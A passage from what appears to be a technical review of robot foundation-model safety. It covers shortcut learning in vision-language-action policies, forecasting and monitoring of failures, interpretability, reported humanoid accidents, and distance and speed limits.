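To test whether this structure causes shortcuts, the researchers built small datasets of a robot putting a bowl on a plate in LIBERO, the simulated household benchmark. They created a false link between the camera angle and the bowl's starting position. Half the data used one range of angles and one set of positions, and the other half used a different range and a different set. They then tested each policy with the pairings swapped, so that a policy relying on the viewpoint would reach for the wrong place.

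The researchers trained a diffusion policy, a small vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and π0. When the training viewpoints came from narrow, widely separated ranges, all three models relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut and led to some successes. Using more bowl positions helped the two models that take language instructions, but not the diffusion policy. The researchers chose ranges where behaviour changed, so the results are good evidence of cause and effect but don't show how much variety a real dataset needs.

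In one test, the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success with swapped pairings fell to zero. A company trying to diversify its data could create the same problem by moving the camera for each new task it records.

The physical test used a robot arm and two cameras. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed from the left, and 20 with a snack bag, filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They then asked the model to move each bag using the view from the other camera, with ten attempts per condition. People watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

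| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Each bag filmed from one side only | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both sides | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images of each scene from the other side | 0.15 | 55% |

The baseline policy often acted on the viewpoint instead of the instruction, even though π0 had already been trained on a large amount of robot data. Adding demonstrations with a third object helped a great deal, although that object wasn't used in the test. If the third object made up half of the recordings from each side, the score for the link between viewpoint and object would fall from 1 to 0.4, because the left-hand view would no longer determine which object to pick up. The extra demonstrations may also have helped in other ways, but the artificial images reduced the shortcut too, without any new demonstrations.

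Another form of data augmentation cuts objects out of the images and pastes in others. The researchers tried it on data in which a banana always appeared with a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon never did. It lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulation of the Bridge and RT-1 scenes. They have not shown that either kind of augmentation works on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

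Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the link score that falls as the sub-datasets overlap more and reaches zero when they share every value. The proof holds only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose two laboratories use the same two objects and the same two viewpoints, but one records object A in 90% of its episodes and the left view in 90%, while the other does the reverse. The bound is then zero, but the actual score is 0.32, about the same as for laboratories with four options each and none in common. Laboratories that want to break a false link therefore need to match how often they use each object and viewpoint.

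### Models that take different shortcuts from the same data

Wrong actions can depend on the model as well as the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the LIBERO viewpoint experiment with more models. With the pairings swapped and the viewpoints far apart, π0 went to the wrong bowl position in 99% of attempts and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same recordings, never did. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier version raised its error rate to 45%.

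SmolVLA avoided the shortcut but still succeeded in only 10% of the swapped attempts, so it failed in other ways. An assessor may find those failures harder to prepare for than π0's, which were almost always the same mistake.

Gerigk and colleagues also added a small network that predicts the task from the image features alone, and trained the vision part of the policy to make that prediction harder, which leaves the instruction as the more reliable guide. With this method, π0 stopped taking the shortcut, and its success with swapped pairings rose from 0% to 48%. The method worked for π0.5 in only two of three training runs, and average success on the familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. On a real two-armed robot, it raised one SmolVLA variant's success from 0% to 100% when cup colour and background both indicated the task. All these experiments used only two tasks at a time, so it is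 unclear how well the method would work on a large mixture of tasks.

A model can also use the instruction and still take a shortcut. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models for a different object in a familiar LIBERO scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model went where the scene's original task would have sent them. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

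This behaviour does not fit neatly into the division between $u$ and $v$, because the instruction and the object's position are both relevant to the task and the false link is between them. The behaviour also means the same dataset can produce two different wrong movements, so an assessor has to know which shortcut the model takes. The shortcut also seems to depend on the fine-tuning data, since π0 and π0.5 followed the viewpoint in the two-task experiment and the instruction in this one.

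To find the cause, the researchers blocked connections inside π0.5. When they moved the requested object, the unmodified model reached it in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the connection that carries the instruction into the image features reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct connection from the instruction to the actions raised it to 64. π0.5 could therefore locate the moved object to some extent, but the instruction also directed the arm towards the old position. In the original scenes, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct connection, so ordinary testing would not have shown that this connection mattered.

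### Continuing the current motion

Some shortcuts come from the robot's joint angles or gripper position, which many policies receive along with the camera images. These readings often predict the next action very well because a moving arm usually keeps moving.

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's post on LessWrong, describes how the student's team spent six weeks training a vision-language-action model to control a simulated humanoid robot for a household-task competition. The loss on held-out demonstrations kept falling, but the robot jittered in place and occasionally jerked violently. The team concluded that the model had learned to continue whatever motion the joint readings indicated but had never learned to start one. They began hiding the readings in 60% of training examples, a share they reduced over time, which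 forced the model to use the images.

The post reports no controlled comparison, and the team's final score was only 1.78%, so the diagnosis is plausible but unproven. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) had described the same pattern in self-driving cars years earlier. It gives the example of a policy whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

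Giving a policy more information can make it worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game that compared driving policies with and without the car's recent path as an input. The policy that received the path predicted held-out demonstrations better but had about twice as many collisions when it drove (6.5 against 3.4).

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that simulated cars had trouble starting again after a stop. They called this the inertia problem. In the training recordings, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so a policy that receives the car's speed as input learns to associate low speed with not accelerating.

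The loss does not reveal the problem because repeating the previous action is almost always correct in the recorded data. Suppose a recording has 200 steps, and the car waits at a red light for the first 100 and drives for the rest. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. It is 99.5% accurate on the recording, but on the road it would never set off. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They trained policies for six simulated robots on pairs of consecutive observations, from which a network can infer the previous action. For all six robots, earlier actions predicted the next action better for the policy than for the demonstrator, and some policies trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

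Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test on a modern robot policy in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The results table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| What π0 received | 80 cm (as in training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and gripper position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
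| The same, with the reading shifted to match the new height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Shifting one reading made every attempt succeed again, which is strong evidence that the reading caused the failures. A robot that repeated its 80 cm reach at a 90 cm table would push its gripper into the surface.

The harm seems to occur mainly when the arm changes to a new movement. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a policy that used only images carry out a simulated assembly task. For ten steps at a time, they substituted the actions of a policy that also received position readings. This made little difference while the arm was in steady motion, but performance dropped when the arm had to locate something and change to a new movement.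 They argue that the readings reduce the loss so quickly in training that the vision part of the network learns too little. Starting from rest is also a change of movement, so the result fits the student's account.

Removing proprioceptive readings does not always improve performance. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of π0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Success was 54.6% without the readings and between 55.7% and 57.7% with them. On tasks with several steps, one design's success rate rose from 28.2% to 39.0% when it received the last eight readings instead of only the latest. Much longer histories lowered performance on the simpler single-stage tasks, the only ones on which the researchers tried them. These results are compatible with the failures at new table heights, because the tests with several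 steps resembled the training conditions, where a shortcut still leads to the right action.

Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier paper rejected causal confusion and attributed the failures to feedback, in which a policy's own actions change what it observes next. In the pen experiment, the shortcut explanation looks stronger, because correcting the reading was enough. Whichever explanation is right, each known case has so far needed its own remedy or costly help from an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works on another.

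### Whether an audit could foresee the wrong action

The shortcut explanation is useful for safety because it predicts which wrong action is likely. An auditor with the training recordings could group them by appearance and list the tasks in each group. If a robot receives an instruction that isn't on the list for its type of scene, it will probably do one of the listed tasks instead. The list for scenes like those in the RT-1 recordings would have included picking up a coke can. This method would also have flagged the alphabet soup that robots picked up in LIBERO-Plus when the instruction named the butter. An auditor could also check how many recordings show the robot starting from rest.

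But the audit would often produce too many candidates. The RT-1 recordings contain many objects, and the formula does not single out the coke can. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which links policies trained on Open X-Embodiment exploit, or which are strongest. They demonstrated the cause in small datasets with deliberate links and inferred that it also operates in Open X-Embodiment.

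The formula also assumes that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each sub-dataset, which is not always true. In one set of recordings from Berkeley, people's activity changed the background when the task changed. An auditor who treated those recordings as a single sub-dataset would miss this correlation between background and task.

Someone with access to a model's internal features can test a suspected link without running a robot. Gerigk and colleagues gave models swapped pairings of instruction and viewpoint, then measured whether the features resembled those for the instructed task or those for the task that matched the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, this measure closely tracked how often the model took the shortcut. However, this method can only check links that the tester already suspects.

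Outsiders can do neither check on the most capable models, because the recordings and usually the weights are private. Xing and colleagues write that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoid Open X-Embodiment and instead collect data by systematically varying some factors while holding others fixed. This should weaken false links, but outsiders can't confirm that it does, even when a developer describes its training recipe in detail, as Physical Intelligence does for π0.7's episode labels.

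A business that fine-tunes such a model can audit the recordings it made, which matters because 40 demonstrations were enough to create a shortcut in the tissue-bag test. Before using the robot near people, it can also swap cameras, objects and instructions and see what the robot reaches for. The business would still have no list of the links the model learned in pretraining.

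## Tests of whether failures can be predicted or detected

Nobody can yet list every spurious correlation that a robot foundation model has learned, but testers may not need a complete list. They can try to predict before deployment which conditions will make the robot fail, or run a monitor that raises an alarm while the robot works. Researchers have also begun to look inside the networks for the causes of wrong actions.

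### Forecasts from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tried to forecast, without moving the robot, how much different changes in its surroundings would affect a policy's success rate. A Google DeepMind diffusion policy trained on more than 3,000 grasping demonstrations succeeded about 65% of the time. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut that to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made almost no difference.

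They took photographs from the start of ordinary attempts and had an image-editing model change one thing in each, such as the lighting, or add a person or a laptop. The editor made four versions of every picture, and a vision-language model picked the best one or rejected them all. The researchers then measured how unfamiliar each edited picture was to the policy:

$$s(o) = \min_i \left(1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right)$$

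Here $\phi(o)$ is the list of features that the policy extracts from picture $o$ and passes to its denoiser, and the $o_i$ are ordinary pictures. The score is 0 when the features point in the same direction as those of some ordinary picture, and it grows as they turn away. (In practice, the researchers averaged over the five or ten nearest pictures.)

The threshold was set to flag about 35% of ordinary pictures because the policy failed in about 35% of ordinary attempts. The forecast success rate under a changed condition is the share of edited pictures that stay below the threshold. If 80 of 100 pictures with blue lighting exceed it, the forecast success rate is 20%.

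Unfamiliar pictures and failed grasps need not be equally common, so the method needed a test on real robots. In more than 500 trials with two diffusion policies and twelve changes, the forecasts differed from the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each measured rate came from about 20 attempts, so even perfect forecasts would have been off by roughly 7 to 9 points. The forecasts also ranked the changes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

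The team used the ranking to improve one of the policies. They recorded about 100 more demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts, then retrained the policy. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, and also improved under lighting and backgrounds absent from the new demonstrations.

The method can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the camera image, such as a heavier object. It also uses only the first image of each attempt and predicts only a success rate. It could predict that a higher table will cause failures, but not that the gripper will hit the table.

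### Running the policy inside a video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a way to forecast the movement as well. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Veo 2, a video generator, on robot recordings. The generator takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's next poses, and generates what the cameras would show. The policy receives these images and outputs its next actions, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and judges whether the task succeeded.

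The team compared these forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. For changed scenes, an image editor altered the overhead view and another version of Veo filled in the other three camera views. The simulator correctly predicted that extra soft toys would harm the best policy least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is modest evidence because it covers only four kinds of change.

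The videos can also show why an attempt fails. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but approached a more familiar banana.

The researchers then searched for dangerous behaviour. They generated table-top scenes with a hazard and kept those in which neither the picture nor the instruction alone revealed the risk. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

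This is good evidence that testers can find some harmful actions before anyone is at risk. But the paper gives examples rather than rates, so it doesn't establish what share of hazards the search would find or how many of its warnings would be false. The simulator also models contact between objects poorly, particularly small ones, and sometimes generates an object from nowhere, so testers should be cautious about a video in which nothing goes wrong.

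Some other video models overestimate a robot's success, which is worse for safety than underestimating it. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that the models it used for comparison often did this. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), such models can show a task being completed even after the robot has missed its grasp. *DreamTrue*'s training method reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

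*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies from RoboArena. But its video model received each session's action sequence, apparently after a real robot had carried it out. This tests the video model's accuracy more than its ability to forecast what a policy will do somewhere new. *WorldFailBench* (2026) argues that a model can match success rates without reproducing how policies fail, so it compares how often each type of failure occurs instead.

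### Disagreement between successive action chunks

A monitor observes the attempt itself, so it can use information that no forecast has. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, an early monitor for diffusion policies. Sentinel compares overlapping action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes eight before predicting again, it has two predictions for the next eight steps, one from the old chunk and one from the new. Large disagreement between them suggests erratic behaviour.

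Two random samples can differ even when nothing is wrong, for example if there are two good ways round an obstacle. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of samples each time and compares the two distributions. Its score after $j$ comparisons is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\left(\bar\pi_{ik},\ \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of actions executed between predictions, $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the old and new predictions for the overlapping steps, and $D$ is a statistical distance. Adding up the distances lets the monitor pick up mild jitter that continues for a long time. A vision-language model also watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress.

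### How to set the alarm threshold

A score is only useful with a threshold, and most of these monitors set one by conformal prediction. The engineer collects several successful rollouts from the policy and records the highest score in each. If there are 19 rollouts and the engineer will accept false alarms in at most 10% of successes, the threshold is the 18th-lowest of these scores.

The next successful rollout is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In general, for $n$ successful rollouts and an accepted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

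$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The scores can have any distribution. With only ten successes, the number that Agia and colleagues had for their physical robot, even the highest score guarantees no better than one false alarm in 11 successes. Some later monitors use a threshold that changes during the task, so that a score that is normal during a difficult grasp can still raise an alarm at a quieter moment.

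The argument holds only if the new rollout comes from the same conditions as the others. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the scores of successful attempts may rise too. If half of those attempts score above the old threshold, the false-alarm rate is 50%, whatever rate the engineer chose. Recalibrating requires successful attempts in the new kitchen, and the robot has to make them without a reliable alarm. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

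### Unfamiliar scenes and steady mistakes

Agia and colleagues tested several signals on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When they changed the box's size and proportions, the policy succeeded in 41% of attempts.

| Signal | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between chunks | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Variation among samples | 28% | 0% | 17.3 s |
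| Distance from familiar observations | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| Vision-language model watching the video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel (chunks and video together) | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |

The distance monitor flagged every attempt, because the box looked unfamiliar even when the policy could close it. The lookup-table policy's warning flag had a similar problem when its threshold was strict. Majumdar and colleagues got useful forecasts from a comparable distance, so how well unfamiliarity predicts failure seems to depend on the policy and on what has changed.

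Measuring variation among samples missed most failures because a policy can produce almost the same wrong movement every time, as Chew Chia and colleagues' policy did when trained on little data. Checking for disagreement between chunks also works poorly when the robot acts consistently as it fails. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

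That model took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is far too slow to protect a hand. On a physical robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures, after an average of 9.6 seconds, and raised one false alarm in ten successes. Agia and colleagues say Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a better measure of distance from the training data in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Their system, FAIL-Detect, learns a flow that maps familiar observations to Gaussian noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to land farther from the centre of the noise, and the system uses the squared distance from the centre as its score. Calculating the score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's chunk comparison.

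FAIL-Detect averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would get 50%. These figures use the best of several failure-detection scores in each test, and an engineer could not have known in advance which one to choose.

The physical tests included folding a crumpled towel that had an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and wiping up a spill with a towel of a new colour. When the researchers used thresholds from familiar scenes, several scores flagged most or nearly all of the successful attempts. Xu and colleagues reasonably suggest that some of those attempts deserved a warning, because the robot often moved slowly or jerkily. But an owner who gets an alarm on nearly every attempt will probably start to ignore it.

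### Classifiers on internal activations

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for VLAs, a small classifier trained to recognize failure from the model's internal activations. At each step, the classifier takes as input the activations of the last layer, from which the model computes its actions. The researchers train it on successful and failed rollouts from many tasks, then test it on tasks excluded from training.

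The failure detector was measured by the probability that it scores a random failure higher than a random success, so 50% is chance. On unseen simulated tasks, the better of its two versions averaged 78%. In a test of 13 tasks with a real arm, it reached 87% on the tasks it had trained on and 64% on the others. The researchers suspect that failures on the real tasks were too varied to share a common pattern.

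The false-alarm guarantee also weakened on unseen tasks, where the rate stayed close to its target in two of five test settings and exceeded it in the other three. But in one simulated setting, the monitor flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, well before a person watching the video would have intervened. Alarms that early may partly reflect which tasks are hard for the model, which would still be useful to know.

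Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that when every step of a failed rollout is labeled a failure, failure classifiers learn partly from what the scene looks like afterward, such as when a cup has already fallen. They trained their classifier only on the steps before a person judged that the failure had begun, which improved a measure of early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30% over the best earlier learned method.

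They also chose the threshold to control missed failures as well as false alarms, so that

$$P\left(\text{false alarms} \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{timely detections} \ge \beta\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates that the engineer wants and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. This requires recordings of failures, which can be costly and dangerous to collect. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run where the method could certify a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier methods. This is a real improvement, but at the low end the target was missed more often than it was met.

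Most of a good monitor's alarms can be false if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of attempts, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also calculate a bound on the probability that an alarm is correct.

Other monitors from 2026 are designed to handle changed settings. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses deliberately altered scenes for both training and calibration. *VLA-Scope* (2026) first checks whether a scene is unfamiliar and identifies the type of change, with 91% accuracy, then separately estimates the risk of failure. This avoids treating every unfamiliar scene as a failure, though the classifier can only identify types of change that its developers defined. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores each moment separately, but still sets its threshold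 from successes on familiar tasks.

### Alarms that measure elapsed time

Some failure detectors may have high published accuracy mainly because failed attempts last longer than successful ones. Simulators often stop an attempt when it succeeds but let failures run until a time limit. If every success ends by step 30 and every failure runs to step 38, a detector that only counts steps and raises an alarm at step 31 has perfect accuracy, although the failed attempt is nearly over by then.

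*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a monitor that combines the unfamiliarity of observations with the variation among action chunks. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. The widest gap was on pushing a T-shaped block, where the clock scored 97% and FIPER 71%. Among attempts still running a quarter of the way to the time limit, the clock scores exactly 50%, while FIPER scored between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough data.

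To confirm the cause, the researchers ran 816 new episodes with the VLA GR00T. Changing only the rule for ending an attempt raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%. FIPER remained competitive with the clock on a measure that penalises late alarms, so the problem lies partly in how researchers score monitors. SAFE had already allowed for this problem by cutting all rollouts of a simulated task to the same length.

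*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested a monitor that separated failures from successes perfectly on one set of simulated tasks but scored 0.84 on a physical robot, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The operator had stopped failing attempts early, so only about two seconds of each recording came after the failure began. A monitor used near people has to work with that little evidence or less, and the robot then needs a safe way to respond.

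The labels also limit what the monitors can learn. Most of these studies define failure as not completing the task, so a robot that presses too hard on a person's finger, as one did in the Pennsylvania kitchen, can still count as a success. If such attempts enter the calibration set, they can raise the monitor's threshold and make it less sensitive to rough contact.

### Uncertainty that one network cannot show

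*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) offers a partial answer to steady, wrong actions. It separates variation that belongs to the task from uncertainty that more data could remove. For an action $x$, an observation $y$ and network weights $\theta$, the second quantity is

$$H\left[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(x\mid y,\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\left[p(x\mid y,\theta)\right]$$

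where $H$ is entropy and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over networks that are plausible given the training data. Suppose one such network always steers left and another always steers right. Neither shows any variation, so the second term is zero, but their combined predictions have one bit of entropy. Comparing the networks reveals an uncertainty that neither would show alone.

Comparing the two networks doesn't help if both have learned the same shortcut, as all three policies in Xing and colleagues' Coke can test seem to have done. The networks would then make the same mistake, and the score would be near zero.

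### Reading and steering the network

Engineers might be able to spot a wrong action before the arm moves if they could identify the requested object and the intended movement inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, took a step towards this. It compared activations inside the transformer with the vectors that the model uses for words, and found directions in the activations associated with ideas such as speed or which way to move. Changing the activations along those directions changed the robot's behaviour without retraining, which shows that the link is causal and not only a correlation.

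A network can contain information that its actions don't depend on. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a VLA's activations how it had linked the instruction to the scene. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, and the study concludes that the fault lies later, in the pathway that produces actions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' experiments on π0.5, in which the model could partly locate a moved object but the arm still went to the object's old position. A monitor that only checked whether the network had identified the right object could therefore miss a failure in which the arm reached for the wrong one.

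The pathway that produces actions is also harder to interpret in models like π0. The action expert outputs velocities instead of words, so comparing its activations with a vocabulary is less natural. It runs about ten times per chunk, and its activations differ at each step and for each future action. SAFE combines all these activations into one list of numbers, and how to combine them is a design choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging activations across positions destroyed information needed to produce actions. Several monitors average activations in a similar way, so they may discard useful warning signs.

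That paper directly examines the action expert of π0.5 and the action decoder of GR00T. One of its methods is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another and observe whether the output changes. The paper presents itself as the first known systematic study of where these components process changes to an instruction. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty from the shape of the velocity field, which avoids drawing extra samples.

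Steering may eventually let robots use failure warnings to correct their behavior. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor predicted the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, and its alarms triggered steering, which improved success in real-world experiments. But steering changes what the robot does, so an assessor would have to test the policy again with steering active, including how it responds to false alarms.

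## Robots in use: accidents, safety limits and standards

In 2026, robots running foundation models were folding laundry in San Francisco and packing online orders in American warehouses. The companies that run them publish how fast the robots work and how often staff step in, but very little about injuries or near misses. Most of the humanoid accidents that made the news happened at public shows or in tests, and they provide little evidence of how learned policies behave in unfamiliar settings.

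### What companies publish

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold laundry in a laundromat, and Ultra's fleet packs orders for paying customers across the US. Ultra reports that π0.6 ran a robot for a full warehouse shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, as in Weave's figures, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

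These figures describe the quality of the service more than its safety. Weave counts how often its remote specialists step in to get presentable folds, so an intervention usually means the robot left a sleeve crooked, though it could also mean an arm was moving towards someone. Ultra's remote staff correct the robot during live orders, which protects the customer, but someone who sees only the packed boxes can't tell how often the policy failed.

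Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, list other deployments, including the humanoid Digit in logistics centres, 1X's home humanoid NEO, and more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries by a robot called Moxi. They don't say how much of this work learned policies did, and driving down a corridor to make a delivery is a different problem from reaching into a cluttered drawer. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, says in *Built for the Real World* that every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers, apart from people.

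Under Physical Intelligence's October 2026 trial service, the company runs the model, while the customer owns the robot and witnesses any accident. Unless they share their records, both may struggle to tell whether the policy, the gripper or the room's layout caused it.

### The accidents on record

In the best-known case, a humanoid robot doing a spinning kick at a martial-arts show in Xinjiang, north-west China, hit a young boy in the abdomen after he leaned in close. Lim (2026) reported the accident in the Asia Business Daily article *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*. The boy was reportedly not seriously hurt, and local media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. Lim describes such shows as displays of programmed moves, so the robot probably made the movement its operators wanted while the boy was in the way.

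The AI Incident Database records that nobody established exactly why the kick happened, and it lists remote-control systems among the technologies implicated. A subheading in Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, claims that engineers said the robot was working "as intended", but the article doesn't name any engineers. Because the cause is uncertain, the accident is weak evidence about learned generalisation. It is better evidence of poor separation between the robot and the children, since the database entry describes a robot performing near them without clear barriers. The boy's mother also complained that staff were slow to react, according to NDTV, which cites the Shanghai Daily.

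Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object, but a resting weight is a poor guide to the force of an impact. The simple formula used earlier, $v\sqrt{km}$, gives a peak force of about 420 newtons when a 2 kg mass hits a surface of stiffness 10,000 newtons per metre at 3 metres per second. These inputs are invented, but the formula shows that peak force rises in proportion to speed.

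Other accidents were worse or may have involved learned control. According to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial-arts demonstration at a museum in Hubei in August 2026. She lost four teeth, and her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements in real time. A learned controller may have been running, but the entry doesn't establish whether the controller, the copied movement or something else caused the kick.

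The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes a larger humanoid that thrashed about during a test until someone shut off all its power. The summary attributes this to badly tuned software that was meant to rebalance the robot. The same fault could plausibly occur in a robot with no learned policy.

None of these reports traces an injury to a diffusion policy or a robot foundation model. In the clearest documented case of contact, GRASP Lab researchers reported that a robot's gripper sometimes struck or closed on a user's hand while π0 controlled it. There may have been other cases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the organisation finds events through a news service and classifies them with language models. The monitor may therefore miss a bruised hand in a warehouse, which is less likely to reach the news than a kick filmed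 by a festival audience.

Companies also have no common duty to publish robot accidents along with the software involved, and they have commercial reasons not to. A former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI alleged in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he warned that its robots could "fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Figure AI denies the claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance, as AllMind reports. Even if the allegation is true, it concerns the robots' strength and not how their policy controls them. Nobody can calculate an accident rate for unfamiliar settings without incident records that include the policy, its version and how the scene differed from the training data.

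### Limits on distance, speed and force

Engineers don't have to predict a policy's movements to limit the harm they can do. One common method is speed and separation monitoring, in which a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person and a safety controller slows or stops the robot when someone gets too close. A simplified version of the required distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B$$

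where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop, and $B$ is how far it travels while braking. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a gripper that approaches at 1 metre a second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in another 0.3, travelling 15 cm, the distance is 0.89 metres. (A real calculation adds a margin for sensor error and outstretched arms.) The policy doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit applies to familiar and unfamiliar movements alike.

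A safety filter intervenes less abruptly. It takes each command from the policy and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a rule. One such rule for the approach speed $v$ is

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min})$$

where $d$ is the distance to the person, $d_{\min}$ is the closest permitted distance and $\alpha$ sets how early the robot slows down. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and $d_{\min} = 20$ cm, the filter allows 0.6 metres a second at a distance of 50 cm, but only 0.1 at 25 cm. If the policy requests 1 metre a second, the filter reduces it. This can have a side effect, because the altered movement may take the arm to positions that no demonstrator visited, where the policy's next action is harder to predict.

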